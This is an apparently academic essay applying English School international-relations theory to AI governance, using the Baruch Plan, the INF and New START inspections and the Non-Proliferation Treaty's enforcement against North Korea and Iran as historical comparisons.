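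Ndzendze and Marwala (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, expect blocs rather than a concert of powers. They describe "AI communities" that form along older lines of culture and alliance, with the United States seeking exclusive cooperation from its allies, China and Russia building their own realms, and many countries in between. They use "pluralism" for a world of several international societies with few common rules, so they hardly address Bull's question about enforcement, but their account suggests an answer. Each bloc might enforce strict rules on its own members and agree with the other on little more than coexistence. That could work quite well against misuse, but neither bloc could enforce limits on the other in the AI race. They also point out that large technology companies can play governments in different blocs off against one another.

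Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in International Society*, apply Wight's three traditions to AI. They find that global rules such as the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics rest on consent and have little enforcement, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which carries penalties. The contrast is fair, but the EU can impose penalties because its members had already built common courts and a common executive. The authors also treat AI governance as a single collective problem. Their call for a more collaborative framework is sensible for data protection or stray AI agents, but it doesn't address what to do about a great power that refuses to slow down.

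### Whether fear of losing control is enough

On a more hopeful view, most of this enforcement is unnecessary. No government wants machines that disobey it, and a ruling party that has spent decades eliminating rivals for power is unlikely to want an AI system that could become one. A state that fears losing control will hold back for its own sake, without being forced to. Wong's case for cooperation starts from such a shared interest. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* reports a related proposal from the Strategic Foresight Group, a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", which would offer shared definitions, minimum safeguards and a collective response in place of heavy regulation.

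The hopeful view is largely right about accidents. A government that puts unreliable software into its own missile warning system endangers itself first. It also has reason to stop AI agents from roaming through its own networks, though it may care less about agents roaming through a neighbour's.

The view is much weaker for the race, because two governments could both be very afraid of the technology and still race each other. Fear of losing control has to outweigh the prize. In the worked example, a government that sees a one in twenty chance of ruin has good reason to be afraid but still gains by racing alone. Fear also doesn't protect a state from its rival's recklessness. At *p* = 0.20, a state that believes its rival is racing prefers to race too, because its payoff is −2 if it races and −3.2 if it doesn't.

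Every capable government would also have to be frightened enough to stay out of the race. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse (2016). When any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and it is often the one that has made the largest mistake. If each government has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the race is safe enough to enter, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% with two governments and 65% with ten.

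Governments also change. Buzan argues that countries choose their leaders in such varied ways that the leaders' quality is close to random, and that rivalry tends to favour the self-centred ones. An agreement that rests on fear has to survive every change of leader in every participating country. A president who worries about AI may be succeeded by one who thinks the worry is foolish.

Fear can replace punishment when every government capable of racing to develop AI thinks the danger is high and can see that the others are holding back. States would still need inspections, because without them a frightened state cannot know whether its own restraint reduces the danger. They would need joint enforcement mainly against a government that is able to race and has little fear of doing so. The great powers have tools to use against a small state, but if the government holds a veto in the Security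 Council, the others may have little beyond the threat to resume racing.

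## International control of atomic energy and the inspections rivals later accepted

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan to the other great powers. An international authority would run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to shield a violator from punishment. On paper, this put the great powers themselves under joint enforcement. The Soviet Union refused. In 1987 the two countries agreed to a treaty that let them post inspectors outside each other's missile plants but gave nobody the power to punish either of them.

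### Why the planners gave up on inspection alone

The plan began as a study for the State Department. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, recruited five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. They presented this conclusion in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

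Their main reason was that power stations and bombs need the same mines and much the same plants, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such a job, and called its motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also pointed out that nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of.

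The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that could yield bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors, and later power stations, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

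Control was easier because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron would do. They also planned to lease "denatured" fuel to national reactors, expecting it to be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that such fuel is not technically possible, although people at the time thought it was. The whole scheme depended on the line between safe and dangerous work, and this mistake put that line partly in the wrong place.

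Barnard and colleagues wrote little about punishing a country that broke the rules. Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise describes enforcement under the scheme as relying more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would have similar ones on theirs. UN guards could offer only token resistance, so the real protection for this very solidarist institution would be a pluralist device, the balance of power.

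### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. Zaidi and Dafoe list this vanity among his reasons for rewriting the plan, along with wanting to limit the risk to the United States and leave more room for private companies. He took most mining and refining away from the Authority and added punishment for violations.

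Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech to the commission on 14 June. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material fit for one
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its licence

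He also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He said the veto must not protect a country that broke this agreement, because the Security Council would not have time to debate. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

This was solidarism in Bull's narrow sense, with a common purpose, limits on the strongest states and a body entitled to act against them. The Spectator (1946) concluded that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to such an authority. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates applauded the speech and then complained to each other in corners that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

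Some Americans also thought the clause was pointless. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war against it whatever the voting rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. The commission acknowledged in its first report to the Security Council, in December 1946, that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence, which no veto can block.

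The veto could not have stopped American bombers, but it would have affected the legal standing of a war. With the veto, an attack on the Soviet Union would have been a war between two camps that both claimed to be in the right. Without it, the Security Council could have made the same attack a police action, with Soviet allies as accomplices and other UN members obliged to help. Moscow's position would then have been fairly close to that of the robber in Bull's comparison of the police officer and the robber.

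### Who would go first

The Americans meant to disarm last. Baruch promised that his country would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system was working and punishments for violations were in place, but he gave no date. Acheson's committee had likewise written that the plan required an end to bomb-making at some stage but did not settle which.

The Authority would meanwhile begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet deposits. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ores, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted in the early stages, then withdrawn and kept its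 bombs.

The plan also carried some risk for the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss it could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Any sequence would have exposed one side before the other, and the United States, which drafted the proposal, chose one that exposed its rival first.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

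Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order on 19 June. His draft treaty banned the production and use of atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. According to a press report in National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, governments would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six.

Gromyko denied the common claim that this plan left punishment to each country's own courts. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The Soviet Union would therefore accept international punishment as long as the veto applied, so the Council could punish a country without a veto, such as Belgium, but not the Soviet Union.

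During the autumn the two sides moved closer on inspection. Kihss (1946) reported in *1946*, a dispatch for the *New York Herald Tribune*, that Gromyko now accepted majority voting in the inspectors' governing bodies. The veto over punishment was the only major item still in dispute. Baruch's text had also softened a little. In the version Gromyko (1946) cabled to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, the permanent members would keep the veto but agree among themselves not to use it to protect a violator.

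On 30 December the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's clause, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and in June 1948 it vetoed a resolution there that would have approved the commission's work. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

The talks ended in an argument about the veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe think they failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of these would probably not have saved the plan.

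They think better terms would have made little difference, mainly because of Stalin. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko's concession on majority voting may therefore have been worth very little.

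Mistrust cannot fully explain why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, since they signed arms treaties during later periods of deep suspicion. Mistrust was growing in 1946, though. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and a Soviet spy ring had come to light.

The American monopoly did more damage, because it discouraged both sides from agreeing to international control. Many officials in Washington expected it to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the precision industry and the high-grade uranium. American officials also wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe while their own forces went home, as OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history, points out. A government that feels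 so far ahead has little reason to give up its lead, and its rival will be reluctant to accept a freeze that keeps it behind.

The monopoly also made Soviet secrecy more rational than it looked to Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to endanger the other. In 1946 a map of Soviet atomic sites would have been a target list for the only country with atomic bombs. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that Washington threaten to bomb those sites unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman did neither, but Eliot's proposal was a clear example of what Bull later warned about, a single state appointing itself to enforce a law that its rival had never accepted.

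The American monopoly and the secrecy it encouraged probably explain most of the failure in 1946. If so, Stalin would very likely have refused inspection as well as punishment, so the failure does not prove that rivals will accept inspection and object only to punishment. The evidence for that claim comes from what the United States and the Soviet Union did later, once each could destroy the other.

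### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study for people who may one day negotiate over AI. They find that a frightening technology can lead even hard-headed officials to back schemes that would normally sound naive, but that their support is weak. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Baruch and his team dropped the idea once the Soviets rejected their terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such research, finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning.

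Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on the comparison, since it is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They also list differences between the two technologies, most of which make AI harder to control. Governments owned and paid for the early atomic industry, while private companies build most AI and sell it throughout the economy. The danger of an atomic bomb was obvious after Hiroshima, whereas the accidents people fear from AI are subtler and more theoretical. For the planners of 1946, uranium was a bottleneck with few other uses. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which has many other uses, and better software can get more out of the same chip.

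Some of the differences are encouraging. Today's great powers know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's powers had less completely opposed interests. Relations have worsened since, but the United States and China still trade far more than the Cold War rivals ever did.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI for later arms control is that more bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. The treaties of the 1980s and after depended on the nuclear plateau, so if AI lacks one, they are a less promising model than they appear.

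### The inspections of 1987

By the 1980s both superpowers had passed that plateau many times over. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. By the deadline of June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

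Each side gave the other a list of how many missiles it had and where they were, and inspectors visited to check the lists. They watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned to make sure that closed bases stayed closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first. An inspection team gave sixteen hours' warning that it was coming and named the site only after it had landed.

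The most intrusive part was permanent monitoring. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, about a thousand kilometres east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile, and still made a permitted one whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Up to thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its gates around the clock. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-rayed missile canisters as they left. Soviet inspectors did the equivalent outside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. These arrangements lasted thirteen years, until 2001.

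Gorbachev had given up the secrecy that Stalin insisted on, and the Americans briefly became the reluctant side. Their negotiators had demanded inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When it became clear that the Soviets might agree, the United States backed away from the demand, partly because intelligence agencies and weapons companies did not want Soviet officers walking through American plants. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe affects open societies as well as closed ones.

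No one had authority to rule on a violation. The two governments could take complaints to a joint commission in which neither could outvote the other. If that failed, either could withdraw on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended after a dispute over compliance that its joint commission could not settle. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. By then the treaty's inspections had long since lapsed. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw, and left on 2 August. Its officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build hundreds of missiles of the banned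 type.

The two governments again disagreed about who had broken the rule, as Bull expected. Neither could claim to be acting as the police, so the treaty ended without a war and both were free to build what it had restricted.

### New START and after

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It allowed eighteen inspections a year and required both countries to exchange data regularly. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine had brought sanctions and travel restrictions. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in response.

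New START permitted a single extension, which the United States and Russia had already used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he called for a new and better one instead of an extension. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said a few days later that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. The two largest nuclear arsenals no longer had binding limits or inspectors, and each side had to use its own satellites and spies to check whether the other was staying within the old limits.

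American officials have said they want China in any new agreement. China has refused, saying that its arsenal is much smaller. A third power that is still catching up has little reason to join an arrangement that depends on rough equality between two rivals.

### Solidarism, or pluralism with inspectors?

Between 1987 and 2020, Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections on three conditions: each inspected the other, each judged the findings for itself, and each could leave. This reciprocal inspection differs from joint enforcement, in which someone other than the accused state may declare it guilty and penalise it, and the accused cannot escape simply by withdrawing its consent. Washington offered to accept joint enforcement in 1946, on terms that protected the United States well, but Moscow rejected the offer. No later arms treaty between them came close to including joint enforcement.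 Great powers have been more willing to support penalties against third states, as with nuclear safeguards. Many governments have also since opened their chemical industries to inspectors.

A solidarist can fairly object that this record goes far beyond coexistence. Under non-intervention, states are supposed to stay out of each other's domestic affairs, yet foreign officers lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory and X-rayed its products. Both governments also destroyed working weapons. On Buzan's broad definition of solidarism, the INF Treaty easily qualifies. The two sides may also have learned to cooperate through it, since they reused its methods for long-range missiles in the 1991 START treaty.

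Pluralists can accept all of these facts. The two governments agreed to the treaty to coexist more safely, with fewer missiles in Europe that could strike with little warning. They did not need to agree about justice or how either should govern its people. Every obligation rested on consent, as Oppenheim would have wished, and inspections continued because both sides benefited. If inspection had created solidarity, some of it should have survived when the benefits faded. Instead, Russia stopped admitting inspectors during a dispute about something else, and the United States had already left the INF Treaty when it no longer thought the treaty worth keeping.

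The pluralist reading explains enforcement better, which is the issue Bull used to distinguish the two positions, but the solidarist reading explains more about purpose, because the rivals did change what they built at home. "Pluralism with inspectors" seems a fair name for the result, as long as it does not imply that the inspectors were a minor addition.

Rivals may not always be able to manage without punishment. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, each had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles could not have decided a war, and the threat of withdrawal was a sufficient penalty. Russia apparently spent years developing a missile the treaty banned, and the United States was still able to respond when it withdrew. Baruch was planning for a world with no national bombs, in which a country with a small secret stockpile might dominate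 the others within a year. His demand for punishment was more reasonable than it now looks, because the more completely rivals disarm, the more a country can gain from a single violation and the less the right to withdraw protects the others.

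## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement against third states

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands almost twenty years before their inspectors moved in beside each other's missile plants. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, five states may have nuclear weapons and all other members may not. The treaty mainly restricts third states, meaning states other than the rivals that made the agreement. By then neither rival would let anyone punish it, but the two might still agree to enforce rules against other states.

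### How the rivals came to agree

In the late 1950s both superpowers were moving towards sharing nuclear weapons or the means to build them. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build a bomb, but the two countries quarrelled and it stopped before handing over a weapon. The United States was thinking of sharing its weapons with its NATO allies. Selezneva (2025) recounts in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that after the launch of Sputnik in 1957, many Europeans doubted that Americans would defend Europe if Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Several European governments considered bombs of their own. To reassure them, the United States proposed a multilateral force in December 1960, under which NATO would receive five submarines with nuclear missiles, but only the American president could release the codes to fire them.

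West Germany was the only strong supporter of this force, and that was enough for the Soviet Union to oppose it. Soviet officials objected that German sailors in the mixed crews would gain access to the missiles. American and British leaders also worried about a German bomb, and about Israel, India and China, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, warned that small nuclear powers could draw the great powers into wars that would otherwise stay local. Kennedy proposed talks on a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Khrushchev accepted at once.

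The talks then stalled for almost three years over NATO. They moved forward again once the United States had let the multilateral force proposal lapse and the Soviet Union had apparently decided to tolerate a more modest arrangement. American bombs would stay in Europe under American guard, and allied aircraft would carry some of them in a war. The treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes alliances, but does not mention stationing them abroad. American officials told the Germans that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, and tried not to emphasize this to the Soviets. Since 2014 Russia has claimed that the arrangement violates the treaty.

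By the end of June 1967 the two foreign ministers had finished a draft except for the clause on verification, according to the newspaper report *Nuclear Treaty* (Press, 1967). The Soviet Union had at first opposed inspections but now insisted that they cover West Germany and its neighbours, whose governments thought their own joint inspectors were enough. The superpowers therefore submitted identical drafts on 24 August with no text on inspections, and settled the wording over the winter. In his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967), Johnson defended unequal rules by saying that "the issue now is not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not". He wanted governments to stop a bad situation from getting worse. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

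The rivals came to share a purpose without their values converging. Each wanted fewer countries able to start a nuclear war, and each wanted to keep its own allies in line. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes Cold War arms control more generally as a way for the two to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared such challenges could lead to war between them.

### The bargain and its exit

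The five privileged states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. The other members promise not to make or acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under Article VI, they also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

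The superpowers' draft of August 1967 had no article on disarmament. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pushed for one. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* quotes American memoranda on these countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American negotiators wanted the nuclear states to accept some obligations so that the treaty would look more balanced and key countries would join.

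The treaty names no penalty for breaking it. A member may also withdraw on three months' notice by citing its supreme interests, the same grounds as in the INF Treaty. Before the signing, a State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while a member, with the plants and material for a bomb almost ready, and then withdraw and finish the bomb. North Korea later withdrew and tested a bomb within four years, although it had broken the rules before it left.

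### How the inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna that governments founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Diplomats call the whole system safeguards. It resembles an audit of a bank more than a search for a hidden weapon, and it works as follows:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the plants that will handle it.
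2. It keeps accounts of the material at each plant and reports what comes in, what goes out and what remains.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's own records, count and weigh items, and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.
4. The agency calculates how much material should be there and investigates any gap. It aims to notice in good time if a state diverts enough for one bomb, which it puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.
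5. If the state cannot explain a problem, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 governments. The board can find the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose penalties.

An audit of declared nuclear material can miss an undeclared plant. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites that inspectors visited, and the International Atomic Energy Agency learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places at short notice.

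The NPT requires full safeguards only for members without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear states choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection and can exclude their military plants. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only particular plants or supplies. The parties to the INF Treaty could inspect each other, but an NPT member without nuclear weapons admits inspectors without gaining any right to inspect American or Russian weapons plants.

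### Exporters and the South African test site

India had not signed the treaty when it exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. They drew up a list of equipment and materials that would require safeguards, and promised restraint in selling the technology for making bomb material. Sarah Bidgood of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies writes that the Soviet Union usually sided with those at the meetings who wanted strict controls. The United States agreed with Moscow more often than with France, West Germany or Japan.

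The controls worked even on countries that had never consented to the treaty, because a seller can refuse to sell to anyone. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) treats the spread of nuclear weapons largely as the outcome of a market in which some states sell, others buy, and others try to block the trade. Without a cartel, more sellers enter and competition among them grows, so one exporter that holds back achieves little unless its competitors do too.

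South Africa was a harder problem for the superpowers because it was outside the treaty and ran an enrichment plant that no inspector had visited. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter that August that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop it. Workers there had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep, according to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

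Washington was wary at first. In *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, the diplomat Warren Christopher (1977) sent the White House a draft reply of 10 August. The draft said that the United States had no evidence of a planned test, asked for the site's coordinates, and complained that Moscow had gone to the press. Three days later, after American analysts had looked at the site, the State Department thought it was probably for nuclear tests.

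*The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (Farley 1977) set out a plan for the next few days. The United States would ask France, South Africa's main nuclear supplier, to join it in demanding a visit to the suspected test site. If South Africa refused, Washington would end all nuclear cooperation. The paper judged South Africa very unlikely to admit inspectors who could identify a test site. The plan would let South Africa dismantle the site without confessing if it also promised not to test, accepted full safeguards and joined the treaty. It also called for acting before anyone took the matter to the Security Council, for fear of losing control of it there.

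Carter told Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper article from that month. Britain, France and West Germany joined in the pressure. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to carry out a test, and it did not carry one out. Throughout these weeks the Soviet press accused the West of helping South Africa build the bomb, while Soviet diplomats worked with the Americans in private. Moscow had no nuclear trade with South Africa to cut off, so it shared information, urged quick action and left the threats to South Africa's trading partners.

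South Africa kept its enrichment plant and continued its weapons programme. American intelligence had judged in 1977 that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*). South Africa built six weapons during the 1980s, then dismantled them as apartheid ended.

Lawyers such as Oppenheim would have said that South Africa broke no rule in 1977, since it had not accepted any rule against developing nuclear weapons. The governments that threatened it mostly avoided the question of whether it had broken a rule by threatening only to withhold their own cooperation, as any supplier may. The Security Council went further that November, when it unanimously imposed an arms embargo and forbade all states to help South Africa develop nuclear weapons. By then apartheid had left the country so isolated that no permanent member would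 veto the embargo.

### The case for calling it collusion

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines two earlier accounts of the treaty in a game-theoretic model. Scholars had tended to describe the treaty either as a grand bargain, which states joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel of the strong. In the model, most states would give up the bomb if their neighbours did, but a few want it regardless. If nobody stops those few, their neighbours will no longer be willing to give it up. The superpowers therefore have to coerce the holdouts, which is feasible because there are not many of them.

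An example with invented numbers shows why the two superpowers would collude. Suppose that stopping one determined state takes 2 units of effort, and that each superpower would spend up to 4 units to prevent further spread. With three holdouts, a superpower acting alone would have to spend 6 units, so it would give up. If the two split the effort, each would spend only 3, which is worthwhile. With five holdouts, each would have to spend 5, and even collusion would no longer be worthwhile.

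Colluding also keeps either superpower from exploiting the other's restraint, since one that forbids its allies the bomb is at a disadvantage if its rival arms its own. During the Cold War each mainly policed its own allies. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear weapons work. Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' turn against proliferation to trouble within their alliances. After getting the bomb, France left NATO's military command and China defied Moscow, which showed both superpowers that nuclear-armed allies could be harder to control.

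The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), a collection of reviews. He thinks that the Soviet Union worried about Germany all along, far more than about China, and that American policy changed because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made sharing weapons with allies much riskier. Nuti's account seems to fit the timing better, since the United States was still promoting the multilateral force after France had tested its bomb. But in both accounts the superpowers had an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and Coe and Vaynman's main contribution is to explain how they were able to act on it. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found that it fitted their theory.

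Their model assumes two dominant powers. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the collection, asks what would happen if the United States became unwilling to keep enforcing the rules, and whether a rising China would share the Soviet interest in helping.

### Great powers with special responsibilities

The Americans instead described what they were doing as a responsibility. Christopher's draft reply to Brezhnev agreed that the two countries "share a special responsibility" for preventing new nuclear states, because both were permanent members of the Security Council and parties to the NPT. Bull's *The Anarchical Society*, published the same year, describes much the same idea. Bull thought that great powers have managerial rights and duties that other states recognise. They manage their relations with one another, for instance by avoiding crises and limiting wars, and use their superior strength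 to give some direction to other states.

In *Great Power Management*, Astrov (2016) finds this theory confused. He argues that Bull's institution is hard to tell apart from the balance of power when great powers manage their relations with each other, and from domination when they manage everyone else. He quotes Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary at the Congress of Vienna, who explained how a few powers could consult the smaller states respectfully while keeping control "by concert and management in your own hands". The great powers would then get a kind of approval for what they had already decided to do.

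In *Great power management in international society*, Cui and Buzan argue that great power management depends on legitimacy, that what counts as legitimate changes, and that ideas as well as the distribution of power set the conditions for it. The NPT fits this account well. In 1815 a handful of monarchs could settle Europe's affairs among themselves, and Castlereagh did not have to promise smaller states that Britain would give up its navy. By 1968 the UN had more than 120 members, each formally equal, so the superpowers had to persuade most of them. That gave Mexico and others enough leverage to obtain a promise of disarmament, though a weak one.

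Great power management explains the treaty's design better than solidarism does. Two great powers wrote the first draft, and they kept their own weapons and their control over punishment through the Security Council. A solidarist who believed that nuclear weapons endangered everyone would have written rules against all of them, as Baruch did on paper. But management alone cannot explain why most governments kept the rules without being threatened. Many did not want the bomb, or cared most that their neighbours would not get one, and to that extent the members shared a common purpose.

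The theory also depends on the managers behaving responsibly. In his 1980 essay "The Great Irresponsibles?", Bull doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union still deserved the role. The later record on North Korea and Iran gives more reason for doubt.

### North Korea: unity, then a veto

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and accepted safeguards in 1992. Within months, inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003, after years of crisis and a failed deal with the United States, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

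The Security Council responded with sanctions. Every sanctions resolution against North Korea from 2006 to 2017 passed unanimously, with the votes of Russia and China, then North Korea's only treaty ally. The first resolutions targeted weapons and luxury goods. The 2017 resolutions banned North Korea's exports of coal, seafood and textiles, limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and required other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years. China accounted for about nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, and China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018.

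This was joint enforcement in Bull's sense, and rival great powers kept it up for more than a decade. They agreed that North Korea had broken a rule, and they accepted some losses to punish it. But North Korea kept its weapons. China was willing to hurt North Korea but not to cause its collapse, which could have sent refugees into China and brought American troops to the Chinese border.

The unity ended when Russia, one of the enforcers, needed North Korea's help. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed tighter sanctions over new missile tests. Russia then began to receive North Korean shells and rockets for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the arms embargo it had voted for. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported to the Council on sanctions violations. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

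The sanctions have no end date, so Russia could not repeal them by veto. It could only end the panel that publicly reported violations. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. The team can publish evidence, but Russia can dismiss it as the work of adversaries, which was harder to do when the panel included a Russian expert.

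### Iran and the veto turned around

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council the next year. Russia and China voted for all four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, although they insisted on weaker measures than Washington wanted.

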